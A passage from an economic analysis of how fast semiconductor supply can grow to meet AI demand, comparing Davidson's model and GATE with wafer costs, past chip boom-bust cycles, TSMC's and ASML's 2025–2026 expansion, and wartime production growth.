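AI companies can easily afford the higher prices. About 60 chips the size of an H100 fit on a wafer. If only half of them work, an $18,500 wafer adds about $600 to the cost of a chip that sells for $30,000, and a $45,000 wafer would add $1,500. The supply of machines is a tighter limit than money. Lapedus (2026), in *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*, quotes an analyst's estimate that TSMC wants about 45 EUV machines in 2027 but could get 38 of the 88 that ASML makes that year.

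### One number for price-performance

Davidson's model and GATE both combine cost per wafer and computing per wafer into a single measure, FLOP per dollar. This measure is enough if money limits the supply of computing, but it can mislead if the supply of wafers is the limit.

FLOP per dollar can rise by a third because engineers doubled the computing power per wafer while the cost per wafer rose by half, or because Nvidia cut its prices by a quarter without changing its chips. A buyer with a fixed budget gets a third more computing power in both cases. But if the fabs are already full, the world's supply of new computing power doubles in the first case and stays the same in the second.

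For AI chips, computing per wafer has risen much faster than computing per dollar. Nvidia's flagship chip cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, according to Epoch AI. The price rose sixfold, while the area of the processor grew by only about a third, from 610 to 814 square millimetres. If the share of chips that work stayed the same, computing per wafer grew by a factor about 4.5 times as large as computing per dollar did.

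If Davidson's 22% cap represents growth in the number of wafers, his model should multiply it by computing per wafer. Using FLOP per dollar instead would have understated supply growth over those six years by the same factor of 4.5. In GATE, even a price cut that needs no new production adds to the compute stock and raises the adjustment cost, as a better chip would.

### Lasting costs, shortages and profits

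The price of computing can rise because chips need more processing steps, because they are in short supply, or because the seller has market power. Extra processing steps are a lasting cost, because every wafer needs them even when the fab has spare capacity. A shortage raises prices only until supply catches up. CNAS (2026) quotes TSMC's C.C. Wei as saying that the bottleneck for AI chips is the company's supply of wafers, so scarcity is probably raising current prices somewhat. A company with few rivals can charge a high price even without a shortage.

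TSMC writes off machines over five years and buildings over ten, according to Jones. If machines make up 80% of the investment, the capital cost is about $8,400 for each 2 nm wafer and at most $9,000 for each A16 wafer. The rumoured price rises much more, from $30,000 for a 2 nm wafer to $45,000 for an A16 wafer. Other manufacturing costs may account for some of the difference, but most of it is probably profit, if the rumour is right. Bajarin's cost per transistor also depends on wafer prices, so part of its rise may be TSMC's profit.

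Fabs become even more profitable once their machines are fully depreciated. Jones found that the cost of making a wafer then falls by more than half, and that chipmakers typically keep part of the saving. TSMC's first 5 nm machines were fully depreciated in 2025, but Epoch AI's price for a 5 nm wafer is still above the $16,000 that TSMC reportedly charged in 2020.

Chip designers earn much more. Bajarin puts gross margins on graphics processors at about 75%, so only about $7,500 of a $30,000 chip pays for making it. GATE's planner counts the full $30,000 as resources used up and pays separately for hardware research, although Nvidia's margin already covers its own research. At $7,500 a chip, the planner would start with four times as much computing per dollar. *GATE* also acknowledges an omission that understates costs, since the chip price excludes the networking, cooling and power equipment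 that large clusters need.

The capital cost of a fab includes its suppliers' profits. ASML (2026) reported a gross margin of 54% for the second quarter of 2026, and its plans to raise the price of standard EUV machines have reportedly frustrated TSMC. Quartz puts lithography at about 20% of the cost of a fab, so a 10% increase in lithography prices would raise the capital cost per wafer by about 2%.

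## Chip shortages and gluts from 2000 to 2023

In past shortages, chipmakers could sometimes raise output within a year by using their existing fabs more fully. New capacity usually took about two years or more, and much of it arrived as demand was weakening. The gluts that followed cost manufacturers billions of dollars and made them slow to expand the next time. Neither Davidson's cap nor GATE's adjustment cost includes this caution.

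### How a shortage turns into a glut

When demand for chips jumps, prices rise because the newest fabs are usually almost full. High prices make new fabs look profitable and provide the cash to build them, so several manufacturers order capacity at about the same time. In the National Research Council's *Roundtable on Models for Cyclical Industries* (2004), Flamm estimates that mass production starts a year and a half to two years later, when demand may already be fading.

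Manufacturers then have good reasons to keep producing. They can't recover much of a fab's cost by selling it, and chips in storage soon become obsolete. Prices therefore fall a long way before output does. Manufacturers cut investment, and the next shortage begins when demand recovers.

Chipmakers also tend to build too much capacity because each company plans alone. Suppose five manufacturers face demand 10% above their combined capacity. If each adds enough capacity to meet half of the unmet demand, total capacity grows by 25%.

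Chipmakers have usually invested the most at the worst time. Tan and Mathews (2007) found in *Cyclical Dynamics in Three Industries* that chipmakers' capital spending peaked in 1984, 1988, 1995 and 2000, the same years that sales peaked relative to their long-term trend. The table gives approximate dates for three later waves of expansion.

| Episode | First sign of rising demand | New capacity arrives | Years between | Demand weakens |
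|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet boom | Late 1998 | 2001 | 2–3 | Late 2000 |
| Memory cycle | Third quarter of 2016 | 2018 | 1.5–2.5 | By 2019 |
| Pandemic shortage | 2020 | Late 2024, for TSMC's Kumamoto fab | About 4 | Second half of 2022, for memory |

### The boom and bust of 2000–2001

Chip sales rose 49% relative to trend in the two years to the third quarter of 2000. Existing fabs could not add much output, because those making nearly the most advanced chips were already running at 90–97% of capacity, according to Flamm. Manufacturers invested in new capacity instead, and their capital spending rose 84% in 2000, to about $64 billion, according to Lightwave's *Gartner Dataquest forecasts decline in worldwide semiconductor spending*. TSMC raised its spending from $1.65 billion to $4.4 billion. Design & Reuse's *Foundry expansions not expected to cause capacity glut* reported that TSMC's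 chairman, Morris Chang, thought strong growth was nearly certain through the end of 2001.

An analyst quoted in siliconindia's *The end of cyclicality* (2000) estimated that a new fab needed at least 21 months from groundbreaking to reach 1,000 wafers a week. A company that broke ground in January 2000 would have reached that rate in about October 2001. By then, sales had fallen 63% relative to trend in five quarters.

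Utilisation of TSMC's fabs fell from 107% of rated capacity in the third quarter of 2000 to 41% a year later, according to Semiconductor Digest, and wafer shipments fell by 53%. Dividing shipments by utilisation suggests that TSMC's capacity grew by about 23% over that year. Without that growth, utilisation would still have fallen to about 50%.

Customers built up excess stocks of chips in 2000, which, according to Gartner Dataquest's chief analyst, inflated demand that year and depressed it in 2001. *Monopoly Behavior with Learning Effects and Capacity Constraints* (Cabral, 2008) reports that some types of memory chip lost more than 80% of their price in 2001. Gartner Dataquest expected capital spending to fall 26% that year. In 2002, the world's chipmaking capacity shrank for the first time, according to Electronics Media.

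Flamm notes that even during the 2001 downturn, production lines for the latest generation of chips stayed as full as possible because they made the most valuable products at the lowest cost. AI processors come from similar lines today, so those lines could stay busy during a general glut.

### The memory cycle of 2016–2019

DRAM is the main working memory in computers and the kind used in high-bandwidth memory. Its price fell in the first half of 2016 and began rising in the third quarter. TrendForce's *Prices in DRAM Market Will Keep Rising Through 2017* (2016) forecast that supply, measured in bits, would grow by less than 20% in 2017, a record low. Early in 2017, contract prices for PC memory were on course to rise nearly 40% in a single quarter. TechPowerUp reported that expansions already under way would not affect the market until the second half of 2017, about a year after prices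 began rising.

Larger additions to capacity took longer. In October 2017, TrendForce (2017) reported that Samsung might raise its DRAM capacity from 390,000 wafers a month to nearly 500,000 by the end of 2018. This 28% increase would raise Samsung's output growth in 2018 only from 18% to 23%, presumably because many of the new lines would start late in the year.

Manufacturers can also get more bits from each wafer by moving an existing fab to a newer process. I-Connect007's *DRAM Market to See Lower Capital Expenditure and Moderated Bit Output* reported that Micron planned to increase its output by 15% in 2019 while keeping production at 350,000 wafers a month. Newer processes could therefore account for most of the 18% growth that TrendForce had expected from Samsung without an expansion.

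Spending more did not bring an equally quick increase in output. Micron estimated that the DRAM industry needed to invest $18 billion in 2018 to increase its output of bits by 20% a year, up from $8 billion in 2015. Actual investment was $23.7 billion, or 32% more than Micron's estimate, according to IC Insights' *DRAM Capex to Plunge 28% in 2019 After Huge Outlays in 2017-18* (2019). Output grew by only 13% in 2018, and IC Insights forecast 17% for 2019. Some of the money probably paid for tools that were not yet producing.

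By 2019, prices were falling and manufacturers were cutting back. IC Insights expected DRAM investment to drop by 28%. TrendForce expected a 10% cut, to about $18 billion, and reported that Samsung had stopped expanding its fab in Pyeongtaek. Across the whole chip industry, fabs started 4.7% fewer wafers that year.

### The pandemic shortage and the glut after it

The shortage that began in 2020 hit carmakers especially hard. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) calls the time needed to resolve such shortages the clearest proof that expanding chip production takes years. New fabs do take years, but manufacturers increased output much sooner. They started 19% more wafers in 2021 than in 2020, while their installed capacity grew by 8.5%, so the fabs must have run about 10% fuller. That accounts for slightly more than half of the increase. Some of the added capacity probably came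 from new tools in existing buildings.

Manufacturers could respond so quickly partly because the 2019 slump had left fabs with spare capacity, whereas advanced fabs had almost none in 2000. A shortage of AI chips that begins when the relevant fabs are full will be more like the shortage of 2000.

The 8.5% growth in capacity was the fastest in at least five years, but only about a third of the initial rate that Davidson's model allows after the wake-up. The comparison is imperfect because the 8.5% includes chips that were not in short supply, and manufacturers still weighed the cost of expanding. But it shows that a severe shortage doesn't automatically produce growth close to Davidson's rate.

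New fabs came too late to ease the shortage. By the time TSMC's Kumamoto plant began mass production, memory makers had already gone through a glut. They had cut investment below what they needed to maintain existing capacity, and SemiWiki reports signs that this capacity had been shrinking since the third quarter of 2022.

Aasholm, an industry analyst, argues that capital spending dropped sharply after the 2022 peak partly because American subsidies led large chipmakers to change their investment plans. So the drop isn't a pure measure of how manufacturers respond to weak demand.

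### Estimates of the supply response

Tan and Mathews compared the turning points in chip sales with those in manufacturing capacity from 1994 to 2004, after removing the long-term trends. Sales turned first in all six cases they could compare, and capacity followed an average of 2.4 quarters later, much less time than it takes to build a fab. They conclude that manufacturers invest on the basis of forecasts rather than waiting for current sales to rise. Good forecasts shorten this lag, so it is a poor estimate of construction time.

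They also estimated a vector autoregression, a set of equations that predicts each variable from the past values of all the variables. The variables were chip sales, the GDP of 25 rich countries, capacity, chip prices and processor speed. Changes in capacity accounted for about 30% of the error in forecasting sales six quarters ahead, which is consistent with new capacity changing the market after a delay.

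The estimate is fragile, though, because each equation has 26 coefficients and Tan and Mathews had only 40 quarters of data to estimate them. At ten quarters, the share due to capacity drops to about 2% and the share due to GDP jumps to 90%, which is hard to believe of an industry with so many booms and busts of its own. Tan's later study, *Cyclical industrial dynamics in the global IT sector* (2011), found that how full the fabs are changes first, followed by sales and then prices. If so, a modeller who waits for prices to rise will date the start of a shortage too late.

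A growth model would need an estimate of how much a given price increase raises capacity after one, two or three years. This is difficult to estimate because high sales lead to investment, which later affects sales. Aubry and Renou-Maissant (2013), in *Investigating the semiconductor industry cycles*, found such feedback in many of the short-run relationships they studied.

For memory, engineering figures give a better idea of how much output existing fabs can add. *The Chicken Game and the Amplified Semiconductor Cycle* (Lee, 2015) cites estimates that moving from a 70 nm to a 60 nm process increased the number of DRAM chips per wafer by about 30%, and that a further shrink within the same generation could add 20%. Manufacturers can also switch lines between products, but this mostly shifts shortages from one product to another. After DRAM prices plunged in September 2005, Samsung moved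 some DRAM lines to flash memory, which stores data without power, and this contributed to a DRAM shortage the following year.

Economists have modelled the effect of construction delays in more detail for shipping, which also has expensive, long-lived equipment and large swings in demand. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey, describes two such models. In Kalouptsidi's, the time needed to build ships slows the response to a jump in demand but leaves the industry with a 15% larger fleet. In Jeon's, container shipping companies learn about demand from recent experience. Removing their uncertainty about demand would reduce total investment by 17% and its volatility by 22%, mostly because they would invest less in boom years.

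If chipmakers behave similarly, uncertainty can make them build too much near the peak as well as too little after a crash, when they should be preparing for the next rise in demand.

### Caution after a glut

The memory glut of 2007 and 2008 shows why manufacturers are afraid of building too much. DRAM makers had expanded rapidly in 2006, partly because they expected Microsoft's new Vista operating system to increase demand for memory. Vista didn't increase demand enough, but each company kept expanding in the hope of outlasting the others. The price of one common type of chip fell from a high of $2.29 in 2008 to $0.58 in the last quarter of that year. The industry lost $8 billion in three quarters, and two large manufacturers, Qimonda and Elpida, eventually went bankrupt. World chip capacity fell by 6% in 2009, after chipmakers cut capital spending by 29% in 2008 and 40% in 2009 and shut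 down many older lines.

The effects can last for years. Four large Japanese chipmakers, NEC, Hitachi, Toshiba and Fujitsu, cut their investment by 71% between 1984 and 1986, although production fell by only 20%. These totals come from the company figures in Parsons's *Stylized Facts of Firm-Level Investment Behavior in the Semiconductor Industry* (1999). The four companies' combined investment, in yen, did not pass its 1984 level until 1995. Flamm thinks pressure from the Japanese government, under a trade agreement with the United States, held back some investment in the late 1980s, but Parsons finds the evidence mixed.

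Fudzilla's *Semiconductor industry's capital spending enters two years of doom* reports an analysis of six periods in which the industry's capital spending fell by more than 10% a year. Most manufacturers waited for four to six quarters of good results before significantly increasing investment again. In a model where fab construction starts as soon as demand rises, construction after a glut would therefore start 12 to 18 months too early.

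Toolmakers are cautious too. *Imputed Cost in Semiconductor Industry* (2012) infers a supplier's priorities from when it started and delivered one customer's orders. The supplier behaved as if a cancelled order cost it about twice as much as a late delivery, and holding a finished tool cost about three times as much as a late delivery. If holding and delay costs both build up week by week, such a supplier would plan its work so that it finished late in three cases out of four. The risk of cancellation would make it start even later.

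GATE's planner knows future demand and counts everyone's benefits, so it has neither problem. Suppose a unit of chip capacity costs $100 and earns its owner $200 if demand is strong, but nothing if demand is weak. The owner breaks even if the chance of strong demand is 50%. If strong demand makes the chips worth $400 to the whole economy, a planner counting that full value breaks even at 25%. The real gap between what the owner earns and what the chips are worth to the economy could be much larger, since the wafer accounts for so little of an AI chip's price.

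In Cabral's model of a chipmaker with no competitors, a planner likewise always produces more and builds more spare capacity than the company would. Building capacity too cautiously can also hurt the company itself. In *Not with a bang, but with a whimper*, Bezemer and Akkermans simulated a European chipmaker's supply chain using four years of data and found that building capacity more aggressively would improve its sales.

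### Orders that customers may cancel

In a shortage, customers have an incentive to order more than they need. A company that needs 100 chips might order 100 from each of two suppliers and cancel whichever order is slower. The suppliers see demand for 200 chips, and if they build enough capacity to meet it, they create a glut.

Suppliers learn to discount inflated orders. Terwiesch, Ren and colleagues (2004), in *An Empirical Analysis of Forecast Sharing in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain*, studied how often a buyer of chipmaking tools changed its forecasts and how many of the forecast tools it never bought. Suppliers who had seen large revisions were less willing to reserve capacity for that buyer, and its tools took longer to arrive. An AI company that exaggerates its needs to get a place in the queue can therefore lengthen the wait for itself and everyone else.

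Paying in advance makes an order more credible. In the example above, if a customer pays $50 of the $200 up front and forfeits it by cancelling, the manufacturer breaks even at a 33% chance of strong demand instead of 50%. If the customer pays the full $100 cost of the capacity up front, the manufacturer can build whatever the odds. The customer then bears the risk, so this works only if the customer can afford to lose the payment.

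Aircraft makers also encourage early commitments. At the National Research Council's symposium, the economist Lanier Benkard explained that airlines buy options on aircraft and get a better price if they exercise them 24 months before delivery rather than 12. Similar terms for chips would reward customers for revealing their plans before a fab has to break ground. A long contract can't shorten a fab's construction, but it can remove the year or more that a manufacturer might otherwise spend waiting for proof of demand.

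### Could AI demand end the cycle?

Global Semi Research (2026) argues that AI has permanently changed demand for memory, so manufacturers can expand without repeating past gluts. Micron raised its planned investment for fiscal 2026 by $5 billion, to more than $25 billion. AI companies also have more money to commit in advance than PC makers did, and the most advanced fabs stayed full even in 2001.

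To justify building a fab, demand has to last well beyond the construction period. Flamm estimates that the PC boom of the early 1990s kept memory demand exceptionally high for about three years. A manufacturer that needed two years to respond would have had about one year of that demand left. If AI companies could credibly promise ten years of purchases, the same delay would matter much less to a manufacturer's profits.

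The industry has been wrong before about the end of its boom-and-bust cycles. During the pandemic boom, manufacturers planned more than $450 billion of expansions, and many believed the old cycles were over, according to Bits&Chips' *Are the semicon industry's bumpy rides really a thing of the past*. Lee argued in 2015 that the three surviving DRAM makers could keep the market stable by limiting their expansion, but gluts followed in 2019 and 2022. Having only three suppliers may instead make shortages last longer, since each earns more while memory is scarce.

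Manufacturers also have to believe that demand will last. 24/7 Wall St.'s *The Semiconductor Upcycle Is Being Driven by Memory Pricing, Not Unit Growth* (2026) describes memory makers delaying new fabs despite the current memory shortage and concentrating on better processes in the ones they have. Micron made the same choice in 2019, but this time prices are rising.

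## The AI chip build-out of 2025 and 2026

AI companies have recently been willing to pay almost any price for more chips, so the current expansion tests how fast supply can grow. TSMC, which makes most of the world's AI processors, has doubled its capital spending in two years, but most of the fabs it is paying for won't produce chips until 2028 or later. New leading-edge capacity is growing at roughly the 22% a year that Davidson assumed, while AI computing power has been growing several times as fast.

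### Spending at TSMC

| Year | TSMC's capital spending | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–2022 | $33 billion a year on average | – |
| 2023 | $30 billion | – |
| 2024 | $29.8 billion | −2% |
| 2025 | $40.9 billion | +37% |
| 2026 (planned) | $60–64 billion | +47% to +56% |

The figures up to 2025 come from TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) or follow from the totals given there. Spending was slightly lower in the two years after ChatGPT's release than in the two years before, although an analyst on the call said TSMC had been short of capacity for AI customers since 2024.

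In January 2026, TSMC planned capital spending of $52–56 billion for the year. It raised the plan to $60–64 billion in July, according to *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that TSMC kept that plan in October. TSMC spent $40.6 billion in the first nine months, so it would have to spend at least $19 billion in the last three, more than the $15.7 billion it spent in its highest-spending quarter of the year so far.

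Doubling spending adds less than twice the capacity when the money goes to a newer process. TSMC confirmed that 2 nm capacity requires substantially more investment than the same amount of 3 nm capacity, and IBS estimates the difference at 40%. If that estimate is right, and all the money had gone to 3 nm in 2024 and to 2 nm in 2026, the doubled 2026 budget would add about 1.4 times as much capacity as the 2024 budget.

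C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said on the company's October 2026 call that nearly 20 factories were under construction (张, *台积电法说会*, partial transcript). TSMC plans 13 leading-edge and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years and another five or six abroad. In July, it added $100 billion to its planned investment in Arizona, bringing the total to $265 billion, but gave no timetable because the pace depends on demand.

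### Waiting until 2028

In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up. He had told analysts in January that TSMC's 2026 spending would add almost nothing to output that year and only a little in 2027, and that the company was aiming to increase output in 2028 and 2029.

ChatGPT came out in late 2022, TSMC's spending began to rise in 2025, and the extra capacity will start to arrive in large amounts in 2028. The gap between the first sign of demand and the new capacity is more than five years, and construction accounts for only about half of it. In Davidson's model, by contrast, chip output speeds up as soon as people recognise how much money AI could make.

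A few projects look faster. In April 2026, TSMC announced a new 3 nm fab in Tainan, Taiwan, with volume production planned for the first half of 2027, at most 15 months later. In October, it announced another fab there, with production planned for the first half of 2028. A fab takes at least two years to build, so TSMC had probably started construction before the announcements or is using buildings it had planned for something else. The second Arizona fab is now due to start production in the third quarter of 2027 and the second Kumamoto fab in 2028, both with the 3 nm process.

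Until then, TSMC is trying to increase output from its existing fabs. It is converting 5 nm tools to 3 nm production, using 7 nm equipment to support newer processes, and closing two old fabs to free up space. This is also a change of policy, because TSMC did not normally add capacity to a process that had reached its target size.

Wei said in January that using AI in TSMC's fabs had raised productivity by 1% or 2%. This is an early example of AI directly speeding up chip production, an effect that both Davidson's model and GATE leave out. The gain is tiny compared with the growth in demand.

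### A shortage that moves along the supply chain

In 2025, packaging and high-bandwidth memory were the tightest stages, with AI chips already using nearly all of the world's supply of both.

By January 2026, Wei considered TSMC's wafers the bottleneck. Cloud companies had told him that they began arranging their power supply five or six years earlier and that he should solve the chip shortage first. Packaging rose from 8% of TSMC's revenue in 2024 to slightly over 10% in 2025, which means packaging revenue grew by about 70%. But in July 2026, Wei said packaging was still so tight that it was limiting his customers' growth, and he welcomed a rival packaging technology from Intel.

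Wafers could run short even though AI used only an eighth of the advanced ones, partly because the newest AI chips need the 3 nm process, which is also in demand for phones. TSMC also doesn't sell its capacity to the highest bidder. It says it does not "play favorites" among customers, and Wei has ruled out sudden price increases of four or five times because customers could not survive them. AI companies therefore can't outbid phone makers for all the wafers they want, and the reserve that Epoch AI's figures suggest becomes available only gradually.

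Memory prices have risen much more sharply. In July, Wei joked that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin, when TSMC's was about 68%. New memory fabs will take time to bring prices down. SK Hynix's Yongin fab, for example, was not due to open until 2027.

Chipmaking tools are the latest constraint. Cliff Hou, a senior TSMC executive, said in September 2026 that the company's estimate of the equipment it needed had nearly doubled in about six months, according to the Tom's Hardware article *TSMC fab equipment demand nearly doubles in six months*. The estimate was 1.5 times TSMC's late-2025 projection by the end of March and 1.9 times by July. TSMC's spending plan for 2026 rose by only about 15% between January and July, most likely because many of the extra tools will arrive, and appear in its spending, in 2027 or later.

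ASML can make about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026 and plans to raise that capacity by 30%, to about 85, in 2027. It plans the same percentage increase for immersion machines, from about 130 to about 170. Chipmakers use these older machines for less demanding layers. In July, ASML was looking into raising EUV capacity by a further 30% in 2028. By October, it was trying to go beyond that, because it expected demand to exceed its planned supply in 2027 and 2028 (Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026)). Some customers had already asked about orders for 2029 and 2030.

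TSMC said in July it foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion plans, and in October it acknowledged that tools were in short supply. Both statements can be true if TSMC plans its expansion around the tools it can get.

Tool production also limits long-run growth. If ASML delivers 30% more machines each year, the number in use will eventually grow by about 30% a year too, however many buildings chipmakers put up. Faster machines and upgrades to those already in fabs would raise wafer capacity somewhat more quickly. Evertiq reports that service and upgrades brought in €3.3 billion of ASML's €11.7 billion in sales in the third quarter of 2026, more than ASML had expected.

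### Less for phones and PCs

TSMC groups AI processors with other data centre and computer chips under "high-performance computing". This category made up 57% of revenue in the third quarter of 2025, according to TSMC (2025), and 68% a year later. Total quarterly revenue rose from about $33 billion to $46.7 billion. Revenue from high-performance computing therefore grew by about 68%, and revenue from everything else by about 5%.

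AI and related chips accounted for about 95% of TSMC's growth, but its revenue from other business did not fall. Phone chips brought in an average of about $9.3 billion a quarter in the first nine months of 2026, up from $8.8 billion in 2025. The number of wafers for phones may still have fallen, because the average wafer has become more expensive.

Phone and PC makers also have to pay more for memory. As a result, Wei expected in January that the number of phones and PCs sold would hardly grow in 2026. By April, TSMC was seeing slightly weaker demand for both, mainly among price-sensitive buyers.

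AI chips can't keep taking capacity from other products for long. High-performance computing already brings in more than two thirds of TSMC's revenue, so taking over all the rest would raise high-performance computing revenue by less than half. At the past year's growth rate, that would take about nine months and leave nothing for phones or cars. Long before then, the remaining buyers of other chips would be the ones willing to pay the most. TSMC has noticed the same pattern in phones, where high-end models still sell well because their buyers are less sensitive to the price of memory.

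TSMC seems to expect AI's further growth to come mostly from new capacity. In January, it forecast that from 2024 to 2029, revenue from AI accelerators, the processors that do most AI computation, would grow by a mid-to-high-fifties percentage a year and total revenue by nearly 25% a year. At those rates, accelerators would rise from less than a fifth of revenue in 2025 to nearly half in 2029, while revenue from other chips would also grow. In July, Wei said that AI demand had become stronger than this forecast but declined to give a new number.

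### Growth in wafers, chips and computing power

| Measure | Period | Growth over a year | Continuously compounded rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC's wafers, all processes | 2025 | About 13% | 12% |
| TSMC's wafers at 5 nm and below | Year to third quarter of 2026 | Up to about 50% | Up to about 41% |
| ASML's EUV capacity | 2026 to 2027 (planned) | 30% | 26% |
| TSMC's revenue from AI accelerators | 2024 to 2029 (forecast) | 55–59% | 44–46% |
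| AI computing power added each quarter | Since 2024 | 150% | 92% |
| World stock of AI computing power | 2025 | 200% | 110% |
| Davidson's initial cap on chip output | After the wake-up | 25% | 22% |
| Davidson's upper limit | After the wake-up | 49% | 40% |

The first row combines TSMC's revenue growth of 36% in 2025 with an analyst's estimate that its average wafer price rose about 20%. Part of that rise came from customers moving to newer, more expensive processes.

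The second row uses TSMC's breakdown of wafer revenue by process. Revenue from 5 nm and newer processes rose by about 62%. At constant prices of $17,500 for a 5 nm wafer, $20,000 for 3 nm and $30,000 for 2 nm, that means about 50% more wafers. The 50% figure is an upper limit, because TSMC has also been raising its prices. If prices had risen 10% for every process, wafer growth would be a little under 40%.

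Revenue from AI chips is more informative than the number of chips, because newer chips are larger and do far more computation. If accelerator revenue has been growing at about the rate TSMC forecasts, a 2.5-fold annual increase in new computing power means each dollar paid to TSMC yields about 1.6 times as much computing as the year before. Growth in performance per dollar, which Epoch AI estimates at 49% a year, would explain most of that gain. Better designs have therefore contributed about as much as the extra manufacturing.

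Davidson's figures describe how fast the industry can expand production, so the wafer rows are the fairest comparison. The 50% looks close to his upper limit, but it measures output, which also rises when a company uses more of its fabs' existing capacity or speeds up its tools. TSMC's 2026 budget gives a better idea of how much new capacity is coming. The company plans to spend 70–80% of it, or $43–50 billion, on advanced processes. At $46,700–50,000 per wafer of annual capacity, this buys capacity for about 0.9 to 1.1 million wafers a year. TSMC currently makes perhaps five to six million a year at 5 nm and below, judging by the same revenue and price figures, so the increase is roughly 15–20%.

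Spending will probably keep rising. 张 reports that Goldman Sachs expects TSMC to spend $85 billion in 2027, which on the same assumptions would add 20–30% of today's output. The supply of lithography machines suggests a similar figure. TSMC could reportedly get 38 EUV machines in 2027. If 14 machines are enough for a fab that starts 50,000 wafers a month, 38 would equip fabs for about 1.6 million wafers a year, or around 30% of today's output.

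These estimates put the growth of new capacity close to Davidson's 22% and well below 40%. His number has proved more accurate than one would expect from the weak evidence behind it, but his model applies it too early. A model that matched this expansion would keep roughly the 22% but start it several years after the first surge in demand. The 22% is far too low, however, for the computing power that AI companies received in 2025 and 2026.

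### How hard is TSMC trying?

Manufacturers may not expand as fast as they can, even when demand is extreme. In the first nine months of 2026, TSMC generated about NT$2.4 trillion in cash from its operations and spent a little over half of it on capital investment. It also increased its dividend and ended September with $126 billion in cash and securities. Its capital spending has stayed at roughly a third of revenue since 2024, and in April it did not expect that share to surge.

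Wei told analysts in January that he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, and that careless investment on this scale would be a disaster for TSMC. He believes each customer's forecast is sincere, but said in July that the forecasts can't all come true: "all the truth together is not a truth." TSMC now sends its own staff to check the construction and power supply of American data centres, so that its chips don't end up in storage.

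Davidson's 22% assumes an all-out effort to make more chips. TSMC evidently hasn't made such an effort so far, so a faster expansion than the current one may be possible. A government or group of customers could persuade TSMC to order more tools by taking over the risk. The extra orders would help only if toolmakers also expanded, since ASML already can't meet demand.

### Terafab and other new entrants

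A newcomer with plenty of money could build despite TSMC's caution, and in early 2026 Elon Musk announced a chip factory project called Terafab. When asked about it in April, Wei said there were no shortcuts in the business. By October, TSMC was in talks with Terafab about using its capacity, according to 张. Wei said various arrangements were possible but TSMC would have to operate the factory. They had not reached an agreement, and TSMC was separately considering sites in Texas for its own expansion.

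If Terafab started construction at the end of 2026 and kept to the times Wei describes as usual, it would start production in 2029 or slightly earlier and reach full output between the end of 2029 and the end of 2031. Those times assume a manufacturing process that already works. An operator without one would have to develop or license one, and Wei says that even a customer moving to a new manufacturing partner needs about five years to reach high volume.

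Established rivals could add capacity sooner. Samsung has large profits from memory to invest, and Intel has support from the American government. Intel could also take on some of TSMC's packaging work without any new logic fabs. But any new leading-edge fab would need EUV machines from ASML, and one analyst asked in July whether competitors might take more of ASML's production slots. As long as ASML is sold out, each machine sold to Terafab is unavailable to TSMC, Samsung or a memory maker, so new entrants change who makes the chips more than how many are made.

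### Borrowed money

TSMC can pay for its fabs without borrowing, but some of the companies that use AI chips have to borrow to pay for computing power. Anthropic's $50 billion expansion, for example, relied largely on debt. On TSMC's July call, an analyst noted that some of TSMC's direct customers were also financing or investing in the companies that use their chips. A chip designer that does this could lose both sales and its investment if AI earned less than expected. Wei replied that TSMC itself doesn't make such arrangements. He had said in January that he had checked the finances of the large cloud companies and found them "very rich".

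Because fabs take years to build, a pullback by lenders is a risk to chip supply. TSMC will need customers in 2028 and for years afterwards for the fabs it pays for in 2026. C. C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but doesn't rule out a dip before then. If lenders pulled back in 2027, AI companies would buy fewer chips just before the new capacity opened. TSMC could still finish the fabs it had started, and chips would become cheaper for anyone with cash. Supply would suffer more later, because TSMC and its suppliers would probably postpone the fabs due to open around 2030.

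## Wartime production, solar panels and other cases of rapid factory growth

American munitions output grew 28-fold between 1940 and 1944, and the world installed about 2,000 times as much solar power in 2024 as in 2000. From 2000 to 2024, the area of silicon that chipmakers bought only slightly more than doubled. The faster-growing industries had advantages that leading-edge fabs lack, such as factories they could convert and tools that many companies could make. After allowing for these differences, past cases support growth of about 15–30% a year in wafer capacity, starting when the first extra fabs open. Growth rates in this section are continuously compounded unless stated otherwise.

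### Munitions

Davidson's wartime range of 20–45% a year covers most of the countries he looked at, but the *Takeoff speeds report* mentions growth as high as 80% in the United States. Harrison (1988), in *Resource mobilization for World War II*, reproduces estimates that can be used to check these figures. Each country's output is valued at 1944 American prices, so inflation doesn't affect the growth rates. The table leaves out Canada, the sixth country in the estimates, because its estimated output in 1940 is zero and a growth rate can't be calculated from that year.

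| Country | Output in 1940, $ billion | Output in 1942 | Output in 1944 | Growth rate, 1940–1944 | Growth rate, 1943–1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.5 | 20 | 42 | 83% | 10% |
| Japan | 1 | 3 | 6 | 45% | 29% |
| Soviet Union | 5 | 11.5 | 16 | 29% | 13% |
| United Kingdom | 3.5 | 9 | 11 | 29% | 0% |
| Germany | 6 | 8.5 | 17 | 26% | 23% |
| All five | 17 | 52 | 92 | 42% | 13% |

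These rates are consistent with Davidson's, but the fastest growth was brief. American output more than quadrupled in 1942, nearly doubled in 1943 and rose by only a tenth in 1944.

The United States also had the most room to grow. In 1940, it made less than half as many munitions as Britain, although its economy was much larger. *McNair Paper 50, Chapter 9*, an American military study, attributes most of the wartime increase to hiring women and the unemployed. The number of unemployed fell from 8.1 million to 0.7 million. Germany had spent a sixth of its national income on the military as early as 1938, and the Soviet Union was already short of workers, but production in both countries still grew by 26–29% a year.

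Chipmaking today has something in common with both groups. TSMC's capital spending is tiny compared with world output, so money and ordinary building materials could be redirected to chipmaking quickly, as they were to factories in America. But TSMC's advanced fabs are full, and the people who know how to install and run their tools already have jobs.

### Aircraft and Liberty ships

*The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the US Army Air Forces, gives several measures of how much aircraft production grew between 1940 and 1944.

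| Measure | Increase | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
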